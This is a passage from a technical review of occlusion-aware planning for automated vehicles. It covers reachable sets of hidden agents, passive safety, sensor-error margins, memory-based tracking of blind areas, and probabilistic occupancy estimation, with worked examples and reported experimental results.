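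Requiring each plan to end at a standstill keeps a safe plan available. Suppose the robot has a ten-step plan that avoids all the capsules and ends at a standstill. It carries out one step and takes a new scan. A hidden agent must now be somewhere that is consistent with the new scan and that it could have reached since the old one. For any given future moment, its set of possible positions has therefore shrunk or stayed the same, so the nine remaining steps are still safe. The robot completes a new ten-step plan by adding a step of standing still, which it can do because the old plan already ended in a stop. The same argument applies after every later step. If the old plan had ended with the robot still moving, the extra step might have taken it into a wall or a capsule.

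In normal operation the robot rarely stops, because it usually finds a new plan that postpones the stop.

The proof requires the robot to combine each new scan with what the old set ruled out, but the algorithm Firoozi and colleagues describe rebuilds the capsules from the latest scan alone. A boundary that jumps between scans could therefore put a capsule across ground the old plan relied on. Kim and colleagues address such jumps explicitly. After any abrupt change in the predicted sets, their method must recheck the robot's backup manoeuvre before the guarantee applies.

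In simulation, Firoozi and colleagues' planner took corners wider than an ordinary planner that ignored occlusions, and wider still when they raised the assumed speed of hidden agents. Planning took 0.037 s on average and at most 0.061 s, compared with an average of 0.023 s for the ordinary planner. They also tested a small wheeled robot at a real corner that hid another robot. It cut the corner and hit the other robot when using the ordinary planner, but swung wide and missed it when using the occlusion-aware one. These tests were demonstrations, and the team reported no collision rates.

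Stopping was also easier for these robots than it is for a car. The simulated robot had a top speed of 2 m/s in the corner test, and the model discouraged sudden changes of speed but didn't forbid them, so the robot could stop within a one-second plan. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs a plan of at least 3 s, by which time the disc that a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s could reach covers 113 m².

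Kim and colleagues separate the safety check from the planner. Their filter takes the command from any controller and changes it only as much as needed to ensure that a prepared backup manoeuvre would still avoid the growing sets and end somewhere safe. In randomised tests against five other methods, it had the highest success rate at every obstacle density.

### Stopped cars can still be hit

Ending in a stop does not rule out a collision, because the capsules keep growing and one of them may reach the stationary robot during the added step. Firoozi and colleagues therefore drop the collision constraint whenever the robot is at rest. They reason that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to suffer a major injury and is at fault.

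Researchers call this standard "passive safety", which means that if a collision happens, the vehicle is at rest. It suits places where vehicles move slowly. Koschi and Althoff used it in a car park, where a test car moving at 2 m/s braked to a stop in front of a pedestrian and drove on once the pedestrian had walked away.

On a road, the objection is that stopping does not slow the other party. A cyclist who hits a stopped car at 10 m/s may be badly hurt. The constraint in *OA-MPC* would even accept a plan that stopped halfway across a main road. Like Zhang and Fisac, Orzechowski and colleagues want a stronger standard. In a town, they count a full stop as safe only if the car is not crossing or joining another lane. Otherwise, it must enter the lane with enough time to spare.

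Passive safety can also demand too much. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that a robot whose sensors do not cover all directions may be unable to stop before every imminent collision. It instead proposes making the robot responsible only for collisions within its observable area. Safety then also depends on agents outside that area taking care not to hit the robot, which is roughly what drivers expect of the person behind them.

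### What happens when the sensors are wrong

All these guarantees fail if an undetected vehicle is in the part of the road that the software treats as visible. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, Theunisse (2024) measured the drawbacks of allowing for sensor errors. The tests used a small robot with a lidar on a model crossroads with lanes half a metre wide. Other robots and simulated vehicles served as traffic.

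Theunisse first measured the errors, for example by scanning a straight wall at known distances. The planner then shortened each lidar reading, shrank the field of view to allow for delays, and enlarged the area the robot might cover. Most margins for the field of view were two standard deviations above the average error, which covers about 98% of cases if the errors follow a normal distribution. Several margins for the robot's own position were one standard deviation above the average, which covers about 84%. These margins make the guarantee statistical, and Theunisse argues that the public should debate how large the margins should be.

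The experiments compared planners with and without these margins. Some planners also kept a record of which hidden areas had been empty when seen earlier. In one test, the robot had to cross between two moving vehicles, and in another it had to pass a parked vehicle near the crossroads.

| Planner | Smallest gap it could cross | Successful passes with a vehicle parked 0.3 m from the junction |
|---|---|---|
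| No memory, no error margins | 3.9 m | 7 of 7 |
| Memory, no error margins | 2.7 m | 7 of 7 |
| No memory, error margins | 6.7 m | 0 of 7 |
| Memory, error margins | 4.7 m | 0 of 7 |

Allowing for errors made the gap the robot needed more than 70% larger. It also left the robot stuck behind the parked vehicle, because the robot's reduced field of view never extended around the vehicle into the lane it needed to see. When the vehicle was 0.5 m from the junction, the robot got past every time.

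To find out which errors were responsible, Theunisse removed the margins a few at a time. With all the field-of-view margins removed, the robot passed the parked vehicle in every position tested, including some where it had failed all seven attempts. Theunisse concludes that perception was the main limitation, but the gap test suggests that uncertainty about the robot's own location also mattered. In that test, removing the lidar margins reduced the gap only from 4.6 m to 4.5 m, while removing the allowance for location uncertainty reduced it to 3.7 m.

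Longer planning horizons made the robot take longer to cross an empty junction. At 10 s it could not cross at all, because the sets for vehicles that might be just beyond sensor range covered every route. *Don't double it* (2026) describes the same problem in planners that assume the worst case for every occlusion, and notes that it can cause deadlock in dense traffic.

Very rarely, the lidar returned no reading from a vehicle on the crossroads, so the distance margins had no measurement to correct. The planner with memory then marked the area as empty and did not return it to the hidden set when the vehicle reappeared in the next scan. Theunisse warns that collisions are likely in such cases.

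*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) illustrates how serious such gaps can be, although the controllers it covers do not use reachable sets. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected and began braking 0.6 s late on average.

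Recent planners still leave most of this problem to the perception system. Zheng and colleagues, like Nyberg and colleagues, assume accurate detection within the field of view. Kim and colleagues add perception error to the safety radius around each hidden area, which accounts for errors in the boundary's position but not for vehicles that the perception system fails to detect.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to choose such margins from data, although not specifically for occlusions. It divides the system's possible states into regions, records the largest perception error in each region on every test run, and sets error bounds that a new run should stay within with a chosen probability. The reachability calculation uses these bounds, so the system needs large margins only where its perception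 is poor. The probability holds for new runs under conditions like those of the test runs, so a developer would need recordings from the kinds of street where the car will drive.

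## Ruling out hidden agents from past observations

Earlier scans can show that a blind area is empty, but a planner that builds its reachable sets from the latest scan alone does not use them. If anyone hidden in the area would have had to cross road that the car was watching, and nobody crossed it, the area is empty.

Software can apply this reasoning in a loop. At each new scan it takes the previous hidden set, expands it by every movement the agents could have made since, and removes whatever the sensors now show to be free:

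Hₖ = { x ∈ R(Hₖ₋₁) : the position of x lies outside Fₖ }

Here Hₖ is the hidden set after scan k, R(Hₖ₋₁) contains every state reachable from the previous hidden set in the time between scans, and Fₖ is the new field of view. The starting set H₀ contains every permitted state outside the first field of view. The hidden set must also include any vehicle that drives out of view, as in the 2026 planner by Nyberg and colleagues.

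The loop never rules out a hidden agent that is actually there, as long as the motion limits and the field of view are correct. An agent in the old set can only have moved to a state in the expanded set, and the loop deletes only states in which the sensors would have detected it.

### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 10 m/s and has to cross a lane of traffic coming from the right. A short wall runs parallel to that lane, 10 m before it, and extends from 6 m to 10 m to the right of the ego vehicle's path. The wall hides one stretch of the lane, but the ego vehicle can see the lane on both sides of that stretch, out to 60 m from the junction. Hidden vehicles travel towards the junction at up to 15 m/s and do not reverse. We treat them as points to keep the arithmetic simple.

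As the car gets closer, its lines of sight past the wall swing outwards, so the blind stretch moves away from the junction. Positions in the table are distances along the lane from the junction.

| Time | Car's distance from the lane | Stretch the wall hides | Where a previously hidden vehicle could be | Remaining hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 9–15 m | – | 9–15 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 12–20 m | 15 m or nearer | 12–15 m |
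| 1.5 s | 15 m | 18–30 m | 15 m or nearer | none |

After 1.5 s, the wall still hides 12 m of lane, but no vehicle can be there. A vehicle now 20 m away, for example, would have been 20 to 42.5 m away at the start, in full view. A planner without memory has to allow for a hidden vehicle 18 m away travelling at 12 m/s, which would reach the junction at the same time as the car, so it brakes unnecessarily.

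The table covers only positions, but the same scans also limit how fast a hidden vehicle can be going. At 1 s, a planner that tracks positions alone must assume a vehicle 12 m from the junction is doing 15 m/s and will arrive in 0.8 s. But any vehicle still behind the wall has covered at most 3 m in the past second. If it can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it is now doing at most 4.5 m/s and needs at least 1.7 s to arrive.

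This depends on the car watching both ends of the blind stretch. If the wall extended beyond the sensors' range, a vehicle could enter behind it at any time and at full speed, so the car could rule out nothing useful from its earlier scans.

### How the method developed

Roboticists use a cruder version of the loop in pursuit-evasion problems, where robots search a building for someone who may be moving around in it. *Rapid Recovery from Robot Failures in Multi-Robot Visibility-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2021) describes how one bit marks each unseen region, or shadow, as cleared or contaminated. A new shadow starts out cleared, and shadows that merge become contaminated if any of them was contaminated. The whole shadow therefore counts as contaminated even if an evader could be in only part of it. Planners for road traffic can keep part of a shadow clear because they assume a top speed for hidden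 agents.

*What lies in the shadows?* (Nager, Censi and Frazzoli, 2019) applied the idea to automated driving, using earlier observations of free space to track where pedestrians could be. Zhang and Fisac describe a method by Neel and Saripalli that uses successive observations to update the limit on how fast an agent could emerge from a blind area.

*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller, 2021) tracks position and speed together. Its hidden set is a region on a graph of speed against position along the lane. The software divides the region into cells 0.2 m long and 1 m/s high and expands each cell at its own rate. With acceleration limits of −4 and 3 m/s², a cell covering 10.0–10.2 m and 4–5 m/s would grow in one second to cover 12.0–16.7 m and 0–8 m/s. The expanded cell is still a rectangle, so it includes impossible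 combinations, such as a vehicle that has reached 16.7 m and stopped. Small cells and short time steps limit this overestimate.

After each step, the software splits the grown cells again and merges pieces that fall in the same grid square, because the number of cells would otherwise grow too large. It deletes a cell as soon as any part of it comes into view, which is safe because a real vehicle is much longer than a cell. When one end of a blind stretch is out of sight, the software adds new cells there at every speed up to the limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that at the corner of a large building their method does no better than assuming the worst. It helps most with narrow obstructions such as poles, bushes and other vehicles.

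To check that the cells covered every possibility, the researchers put 1,000 simulated vehicles with random positions, speeds and accelerations into the blind areas of three scenes. The tracked set contained all the vehicles that stayed hidden. In one scene, the ego vehicle drove at 10 m/s and another car at 5 m/s, and the method gradually ruled out fast hidden vehicles. With the two speeds swapped, it ruled out slow ones, because a slow vehicle could not have stayed hidden behind the faster car. But vehicles that accelerate at random rarely do anything extreme, so the test provides little evidence about the edges of the set, where a mistake would matter most.

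They also compared a simple planner using the tracked set with one using the worst-case assumptions of Orzechowski and colleagues. Tracking almost emptied the hidden set in about 3.5 s when the car had to merge past a fixed obstacle, and in about 2.5 s when a slow-moving vehicle blocked the view at a junction. In both cases the car braked less and kept a higher speed with tracking than with the worst-case assumptions.

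Theunisse objects that this method follows only the centre line of each lane. Once the centre line is in view, the software treats the full width of the lane as visible, so the guarantee fails because the software could miss a motorcycle near the edge.

*Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) tracks areas instead. It fills each blind area with points that can move at any speed up to a maximum, so the points cover agents of every shape and orientation. In lanes the points can move forwards and sideways but not backwards, while on pavements and crossings they can move in any direction at a lower speed. However, the planner also allows for obstacles in gaps too small to hold a real vehicle. The method doesn't record speed, so it allows a vehicle that must have been moving slowly a moment ago to be at maximum speed now.

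Theunisse tested this method in six traffic situations on the model crossroads. Tracking shortened the crossing time in all six when there were no margins for sensor error, but with margins it shortened it significantly in only three. Theunisse calls the advantage "mostly all or nothing". The biggest gains came when a departing vehicle blocked the robot's view of the next lane for a long time. In two of the three situations without a significant gain, the margins meant the robot could see too little of the lane to establish that it was empty. In the third, they made the robot wait for a larger gap, and while it waited it lost the information it needed about the lane.

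### Late messages and fast roads

Other vehicles and roadside units can report by radio on some areas the car cannot see, but their messages arrive late. Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (*Share the Unseen*, 2024) use the same loop to correct for the delay. They take the area the sender could not see, expand it by the distance traffic could have covered since, and keep only the overlap with the car's existing hidden set. If a message is 0.3 s old and the top speed is 15 m/s, a hidden vehicle could have advanced 4.5 m into the part of the lane that the sender reported as free.

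In a simulated left turn, a building and a passing car both blocked the view. With neither tracking nor a roadside sensor, the ego vehicle came to a full stop. Adding only the sensor made no difference, because the passing car hid the same stretch of lane from the sensor and the ego vehicle. Tracking alone let the ego vehicle turn without stopping, although it still slowed for the building. With both tracking and the sensor, it kept its target speed throughout. In a later trial at a truck maker's test track, a construction truck hid the opposing lane from an articulated lorry and from a parked truck that was sending its observations. The software correctly continued to treat the lane behind the construction truck as clear, and it kept working when several messages went missing.

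On motorways, the speed of hidden traffic matters more than its exact position. According to the thesis *Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Highway Driving*, earlier methods were so cautious at high speed that they caused frequent, excessive braking. The thesis proposes tracking bounds on hidden vehicles' speeds and proves that the resulting trajectories are collision-free. Nyberg, van Haastregt and Tumova (2024) take the same approach in *Highway-Driving with Safe Velocity Bounds on Occluded Traffic*.

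An example shows what such limits can achieve. Suppose a lorry doing 25 m/s hides a 20 m stretch of the next lane, and the blind stretch moves along with it. A vehicle that has stayed hidden for 5 s has travelled between 105 m and 145 m, so it has averaged 21 to 29 m/s. It could have started braking a moment ago, though. If vehicles can brake at b and the blind stretch has length L, the lowest speed a vehicle can reach before it drops back into view is

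25 − √(2bL)

With braking at 8 m/s², the formula gives about 7 m/s, so the planner no longer has to allow for a stationary car beside the lorry. If the blind stretch were 40 m long, the formula would give a negative value, and the planner would have to allow for a stationary car again.

Tracking speeds takes extra computation, and some planners still leave it out. The 2026 planner from Nyberg and colleagues tracks only positions and assumes a hidden vehicle may be moving at any speed up to the maximum.

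### Tracking with phantoms

A phantom-based planner can also use the tracked set to decide where to place its phantoms. Moller and colleagues did this in *From Shadows to Safety*, placing phantoms only where an agent could have stayed hidden. In simulation, they found that combining the two methods improved the car's awareness of its surroundings and balanced early caution against traffic flow. They say the approach still needs validation in real traffic.

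### How much memory helps

Tan and colleagues measured how many hidden agents a longer memory rules out. They used eight scenes from a public collection of traffic recordings by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. They drew the scenes at random from those with a blind area that mattered to the car's plans, and kept all eight whatever the results.

For each place where a vehicle or pedestrian could be hidden now, the software tries several speeds and past movements and traces each possible history backwards, frame by frame. It rejects a history that enters space the sensors showed to be empty, overlaps a detected road user, leaves the permitted parts of the map or requires an impossible movement. It continues to treat the place as possibly occupied if at least one history is valid in all the stored frames.

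| Frames of memory | Vehicle places | Pedestrian places | Total | Reduction in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,392 | 343 | 3,735 | – |
| 5 | 3,155 | 311 | 3,466 | 7.19% |
| 10 | 2,993 | 289 | 3,282 | 12.13% |
| 20 | 2,777 | 268 | 3,046 | 18.45% |

The counts are averages per scene. The total was still falling after twenty frames, which is about two seconds at the usual rate for these recordings. The number of places where a vehicle could be hidden fell by 18.12%, and the number for pedestrians fell by 21.67%. Pedestrians are easier to rule out because they cannot have come from far away, whereas a vehicle may have driven up a long corridor that was out of view.

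The reduction ranged from 4.57% to 35.44% across scenes. It was large where the car's movement opened up new views and small where the same objects kept blocking the view of the road. Tan and colleagues describe the percentages in the table as averages of the reductions in each scene, but the percentages match the fall in the average counts, a calculation that gives more weight to scenes with many hidden places.

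A planner responds to the most dangerous possibility left, and the software could not rule out several fast vehicles in corridors that stayed out of sight, so an 18% cut in hidden places does not imply 18% less braking. The software also tries only a limited number of histories for each place, so it may rule out a place that a real vehicle could have reached in some other way. The loop described earlier avoids this mistake because it expands the whole set of possibilities.

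The surviving places are the starting points for the search described earlier, which looks for the hidden vehicle that does the most damage after the car's best response. If J(e, h) is the car's score when it makes response e to hidden trajectory h, the search looks for

min over h of [ max over e of J(e, h) ]

A collision scores minus infinity. The search stops when it finds no hidden vehicle that would hit the car on its latest plan, when the score stops falling, when the car cannot avoid a collision, or when the budget runs out.

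The search found six hidden vehicles, or attackers, and the car could avoid all of them. Its final scores against them averaged 91.24 out of 100. A planner that treated every collision on its original path as unavoidable would have overestimated all six threats.

Besides missing attackers, the finite search may miss a better response, which makes an attacker look more damaging than it is. It also chooses each response using the hidden vehicle's whole trajectory. A real car has to see the vehicle first, so some of the six might be harder to avoid on the road.

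Eight scenes are too few to show that unavoidable attackers are rare. Even if the search had been perfect, finding none in eight random scenes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 31%. Tan and colleagues also did not compare the attackers found using a short memory with those found using a long one, so it is unclear whether the extra frames ruled out any of the dangerous ones.

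### How a missed detection clears the road

When a planner computes each hidden set from the previous one, a sensor error can last much longer than the single scan it would affect without memory, because expanding an empty set gives another empty set. The formula cannot restore a wrongly deleted agent unless new vehicles can enter from outside the field of view.

In the junction example, suppose a slow van is 13 m away when it emerges from behind the wall at 1.5 s, but the lidar returns no reading from it. The software marks that part of the lane as free, and the hidden set becomes empty. Because the software has not detected the van, it also treats the road behind the van as visible. If the next scan detects the van, a planner that keeps a separate list of detected vehicles can respond to it, but the planner no longer accounts for a cyclist riding behind the van. In the case Theunisse reported,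 the software lost track of the vehicle as well.

Agents that break the assumed rules cause the same problem even when the sensors are perfect. If a van starting 15 m from the junction reversed at 2.5 m/s, after 1.5 s it would be nearly 19 m away, still behind the wall but in a place the software has ruled out. Theunisse warns that a vehicle travelling well over the speed limit could disappear from the hidden set in a similar way.

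The simplest safeguard is to shrink the field of view, as Nyberg and colleagues (2026) suggest. They add that the guarantee would then hold only if the enlarged blind areas contained every state a hidden agent could be in. Theunisse's software also shrinks the view by the top speed multiplied by the processing delay, which comes to 1.5 m for traffic at 15 m/s and a delay of 0.1 s. These margins protect against errors at the edge of the view, but not against the sensors missing a vehicle in the middle of it.

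In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg and colleagues count a point as free only once the car has enough measurements to remove all uncertainty. If a sensor missed a vehicle in one scan in a thousand, and the misses were independent, requiring two clear scans would cut the rate to one in a million. Real misses may not be independent, since a surface that reflects one laser pulse badly will probably reflect the next badly too. Waiting for more scans also delays the car.

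Theunisse proposes correcting the remaining errors by putting any lidar detection on the road back into the hidden set. This works only after the sensors have detected the missed vehicle.

Tan and colleagues check each hidden place against a fixed number of past frames, so a false clearing would stop affecting the result once the faulty frame dropped out. Using fewer frames discards errors sooner, but it also discards good evidence. In their eight scenes, using 5 frames instead of 20 left about 420 more possible hiding places per scene.

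## Estimating whether a hidden area is occupied

A planner can use earlier scans to rule out some hiding places, but the scans don't show which of the remaining ones are likely to be occupied. The planner needs a probability for each to treat likely hiding places differently from unlikely ones.

Many systems store these probabilities in an occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground into cells and gives each one the probability that something is in it. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard version, which treats every cell as independent of the others. This keeps the calculation manageable. A grid of 70 by 60 cells has 2⁴²⁰⁰ possible arrangements of occupied and free cells, but if the cells are independent, the software needs to store only 4,200 numbers. However, the grid cannot represent how the occupancy of one cell depends on that of another.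 If a hidden car is equally likely to be in either of two parking spaces, all the cells in both spaces get 0.5, and nothing in the grid records that exactly one space is full.

*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) gives a cell the value 1 if the sensors detect something there, 0 if they show it to be free, and 0.5 if it is hidden. The 0.5 means only that the software has no information favouring either answer. It can't be a measured frequency. If a van hid 20 cells and each had an independent, even chance of being occupied, the space behind the van would be empty about once in a million times. If one van in five had a single person behind it, equally likely to be in any of the 20 cells, each cell would be occupied 1% of the time.

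A cell can also end up at 0.5 because two pieces of evidence conflict. To distinguish this from a lack of evidence, Itkina and colleagues use evidential theory, which divides a total weight of 1 among "occupied", "free" and "either". An unseen cell starts with all its weight on "either". If one visible driver's behaviour then suggests a 0.9 chance that the cell is occupied and another's suggests 0.1, the combined weights with the researchers' settings are about 0.495 for "occupied", 0.495 for "free" and 0.01 for "either". The starting and combined weights both convert to a probability of 0.5, but the combined weights show that there is strong, contradictory evidence about the cell.

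### Updating on an empty gap and a braking driver

Suppose there is a pedestrian behind a van with probability 0.2, and a pedestrian who is there steps out with probability 0.3 in each second. Three seconds pass and nobody appears. A pedestrian would stay hidden that long with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, whereas an empty gap is certain to produce nobody. Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.343) / (0.2 × 0.343 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.0686 / 0.8686 ≈ 0.08

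The result depends on how readily hidden pedestrians step out:

| Time with nobody appearing | Probability if pedestrians emerge at 0.3 per second | Probability if they emerge at 0.05 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 s | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 s | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 10 s | 0.007 | 0.13 |

Unlike the elimination method, waiting never brings the probability to zero. It may not even lower the probability, because a pedestrian who is letting the car pass will stay put as long as the car keeps coming.

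Other people's behaviour provides evidence too. Suppose a visible driver ahead can see into an area that is hidden from the ego vehicle. The driver brakes with probability 0.6 if someone is there and 0.1 if the area is free. If the prior probability that the area is occupied is 0.05 and the driver brakes, the new probability is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

If the driver doesn't brake, the probability falls to about 0.02. Braking is six times as likely when someone is there as when no one is, so seeing the driver brake multiplies the odds that someone is there by six, whatever the prior. Braking would raise a prior of 0.01 only to about 0.06, and a prior of 0.2 to 0.6.

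The 0.1 probability of braking when the hidden area is free also needs to be chosen carefully. *Don’t double it* points out that a driver may slow because of congestion or an unexpected parking space. On a street where drivers often look for parking, that probability might be 0.3. Seeing a driver brake would then raise the probability that the area is occupied from 0.05 to only about 0.10.

### Treating drivers as sensors

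Afolabi and colleagues measured such probabilities in a driving simulator. Five people drove towards a crossing beside a bus stop, and in half the trials a pedestrian appeared from behind the stop. Some pedestrians crossed boldly, some waited for the car to slow, and others stayed at the roadside. The experiment produced 1,440 approaches of 5 to 10 seconds each.

The software grouped the drivers' recent speeds, accelerations and distances from the crossing into ten typical actions. It used a fifth of the data to estimate how often each action occurred when a given cell was occupied and when it was free. It then applied Bayes' rule to each cell that the driver could see but the ego vehicle, following in the next lane, could not.

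The researchers scored the maps by measuring how far each occupied or free cell was from the nearest cell of the same kind in the true map, so a perfect map scores 0. The average error was 0.169 with the driver's actions and 1.085 without them. The gap was largest at the start of the approach and small by the end. However, the comparison grid used no evidence about the hidden area, and the same five drivers supplied both the training and the test data.

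Afolabi and colleagues also tested the model on real video from a driving dataset, this time estimating where a pedestrian was rather than whether one was present. A uniform guess gave the true location a probability of 0.064. The model raised this to 0.257 when the driver had stopped, but only to 0.080 when the driver was slowing. When the driver was moving fast, the model gave the true location a probability of 0.002, much worse than guessing. They explain that steady driving reveals little without more context and that such cases were rare in their data.

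A driver may hold the same steady speed on an open road or behind a line of traffic, so Itkina and colleagues designed their method to keep both possibilities. A neural network takes one second of a visible driver's motion and produces 100 possible maps of the area ahead of the driver, each with a probability. The software then combines the most likely maps from all the visible drivers, using the evidential weights described above. In one scene, four drivers had all stopped for a car that the ego vehicle could not see, and the combined map correctly showed the hidden area as occupied.

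They used overhead recordings of one junction without traffic lights, so they knew what was behind each vehicle. The test set contained 578 ego vehicles. For comparison, they extended the 2017 method to several drivers.

| Method | Accuracy on occupied hidden cells | Accuracy on free hidden cells | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method, extended | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| 2021 method | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

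The 2021 method has higher overall accuracy but misses twice as many of the occupied cells. Overall accuracy is almost the same as accuracy on free cells because only about 1% to 2% of the scored cells were occupied. Marking every hidden cell as free would therefore have been about 98% accurate while finding no occupied cells. Itkina and colleagues argue that their maps capture the layout of the hidden area better, and their maps have slightly lower error on the 2017 measure (1.353 against 1.400, after the researchers divided both by 100).

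### Why planners could not use the grids

In *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models*, Christianos, Karkus and colleagues (2023) found these predictions hard to use because a grid contains no speeds, headings or future paths. Even a perfectly accurate grid would not show whether the object behind a lorry was a parked car or a cyclist about to cross.

BiVO has two stages. The first follows Itkina and colleagues and produces a grid from the behaviour of visible drivers. The second uses the grid and the road layout to generate up to 1,000 trajectories that road users might follow out of the hidden areas. The planner then penalises each route for possible collisions, weighted by the probability that any hidden agent exists. That probability is a separate input, because the second stage learned only from trajectories that started in hidden areas and so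 models how hidden agents move if they are there.

Christianos and colleagues tested the planner on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. In 98% of the test scenes, knowing about the hidden agents would not have changed the chosen trajectory. The planners' choices were scored with a penalty covering collision risk, effort, lane-keeping and progress. The table shows how much higher each planner's penalty was than that of a planner that knew where the hidden agents were and how they would move. "Critical" scenes are those in which the hidden agents affected the best choice.

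| Planner | Extra cost, all scenes | Extra cost, critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden agents | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Puts vehicles in the grid's most probable cells | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| BiVO | 8.9% | 6.0% |

The planner that used the grid did worse than one that ignored hidden agents, even in the critical scenes. BiVO helped in those scenes but worsened results in ordinary driving. When the planners drove through the recordings step by step, the differences shrank to less than 1%, and BiVO did slightly better than the planner that knew about every recorded agent. The researchers suggest one reason could be that some hidden agents are missing from the recordings.

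### Accuracy in hidden areas

Newer networks estimate occupancy and motion together. *Scene Informer* (2023) places points in a hidden area and predicts the probability that each point is occupied and the likely trajectories of an agent there. *Don’t double it* introduces MatchInformer, which builds on Scene Informer. Scene Informer often marks a cluster of points around one car as occupied, which gives the planner many copies of the same hazard. During training, MatchInformer matches each real agent to a single prediction, so it learns to mark fewer points.

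*Don't double it* also shows that the usual accuracy measures can mislead. Scene Informer's creators reported its sensitivity (the share of occupied points it marks) and specificity (the share of free points it leaves unmarked). Suppose 20 of 10,000 points are occupied and a network scores 90% on both measures. It marks 18 of the occupied points but also 998 free ones, so fewer than 2% of the points it marks are occupied. The MatchInformer team measured this share for Scene Informer at 1.84%.

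They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The table gives their results alongside those of other methods. The scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and measure | Observed vehicles or whole scene | Hidden areas |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks compared in 2024, vehicle occupancy (AUC, maximum 1) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.17–0.19 |
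| PanoOcc, 3D occupancy from cameras (overlap with the true map, maximum 100) | 42.2 | 30.1 |
| PanoOcc with a diffusion model added, same measure | 43.1 | 36.8 |
| Scene Informer, correlation at the exact point | – | 0.13–0.20 |
| MatchInformer, correlation at the exact point | – | 0.18–0.27 |
| MatchInformer, correlation within 2 m | – | 0.28–0.40 |

The first row comes from *HGNET* (2024), which used a benchmark based on Waymo's recordings. The camera results come from *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its diffusion model learns what complete street scenes look like and uses this to fill in what the cameras miss. The score averages over 17 classes that include road surface, pavement and vegetation, so a high score doesn't mean the model can find hidden pedestrians. The ground-truth maps come from lidar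 scans, which may also miss part of the hidden area.

Many current benchmarks leave out hidden areas. *CGOcc*, a camera-based method from November 2026, follows the common practice of scoring only the parts of the scene visible to the cameras. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *PanoBench* that this practice rewards networks for measuring the distance to visible surfaces instead of reconstructing whole objects. Their own benchmark scores a hidden object if any part of it was visible within a recent window of frames, so it still leaves out a child who was hidden behind a van for that whole window.

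Remembering an object is easier than inferring one that the sensors have never detected. In one example from *Don't double it*, both networks kept track of a car that had driven out of view, but neither indicated a second car that had never been visible. In *BeyondSight*, Papais (2026) presents a driving model that keeps a record of road users after they disappear. An earlier model, SparseDrive, stopped tracking a hidden road user and planned a path across that road user's future route, while BeyondSight left more room.

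World models, which predict how a scene will develop, can also fail to track hidden objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) compares six video generators on tasks such as following balls behind a screen. In one generator's output, balls came out from behind the screen in a way that did not fit their earlier paths. A model trained for such tasks correctly tracked a ball under a moving cup.

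Other teams use models that combine images with language. In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) train them on explanations written by GPT-5 to pick out the hidden agents that most affect the car's plan. The model in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) treats the brake lights of a car ahead as a sign of a possible hidden hazard and recommends slowing down. At blind crossings and junctions, training led it to report fewer unsupported hazards but also made it worse at identifying the real one.

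### Where the base rates come from

The prior of 0.2 in the pedestrian example was an assumption. To estimate it for a real street, a developer would have to decide which gaps are similar enough to compare and count how often they contain someone. A citywide average would be too low outside a school when classes end and too high there at midnight.

Counting people in hidden areas is difficult because a car's recordings omit anyone it never detected. Recordings from above avoid this, but they cover only a few places. A car can also check behind a van after passing it, but it will miss anyone who has already walked away.

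Hidden agents often appear at artificial rates in experiments. Afolabi and colleagues made the pedestrian appear in half the trials, partly so that drivers would not always expect one. Papais tested BeyondSight on 600 samples chosen because a hidden agent would come within 12 m of the car's planned path. Such samples are useful for comparing methods, but a prior or false-alarm rate taken from them would be badly wrong on ordinary streets.

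Jia and colleagues added artificial pursuing vehicles to their training data, starting them at random hidden positions and speeds. The extra data improved the average shortest time to collision to 7.7 s, from 4.9 s for the same network trained only on real recordings. Their risk map runs from 0 to 1, but a value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that the area is occupied, because the team chose how many dangerous vehicles to add.

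Training can distort the probabilities even when the data are realistic. Occupied points are so rare that a network could do well by never predicting one, so Scene Informer's training gives errors on occupied points 50 times the weight. If the true probability is p, the output that minimises the weighted error is

q = 50p / (50p + 1 − p)

A point with a true probability of 1% therefore gets an output of about 0.34, and one with 2% gets about 0.5. A developer who knows the weight can reverse the formula, but a planner that uses the output as a probability will greatly overestimate the danger. Itkina and colleagues also gave rare occupied cells more weight. Their grids had a mean squared error of 0.173 on hidden cells, compared with about 0.015 for a grid of all zeros.

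### Testing probabilities of rare events

Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. Accuracy and correlation don't measure calibration, because they depend only on which cells a network marks as occupied.

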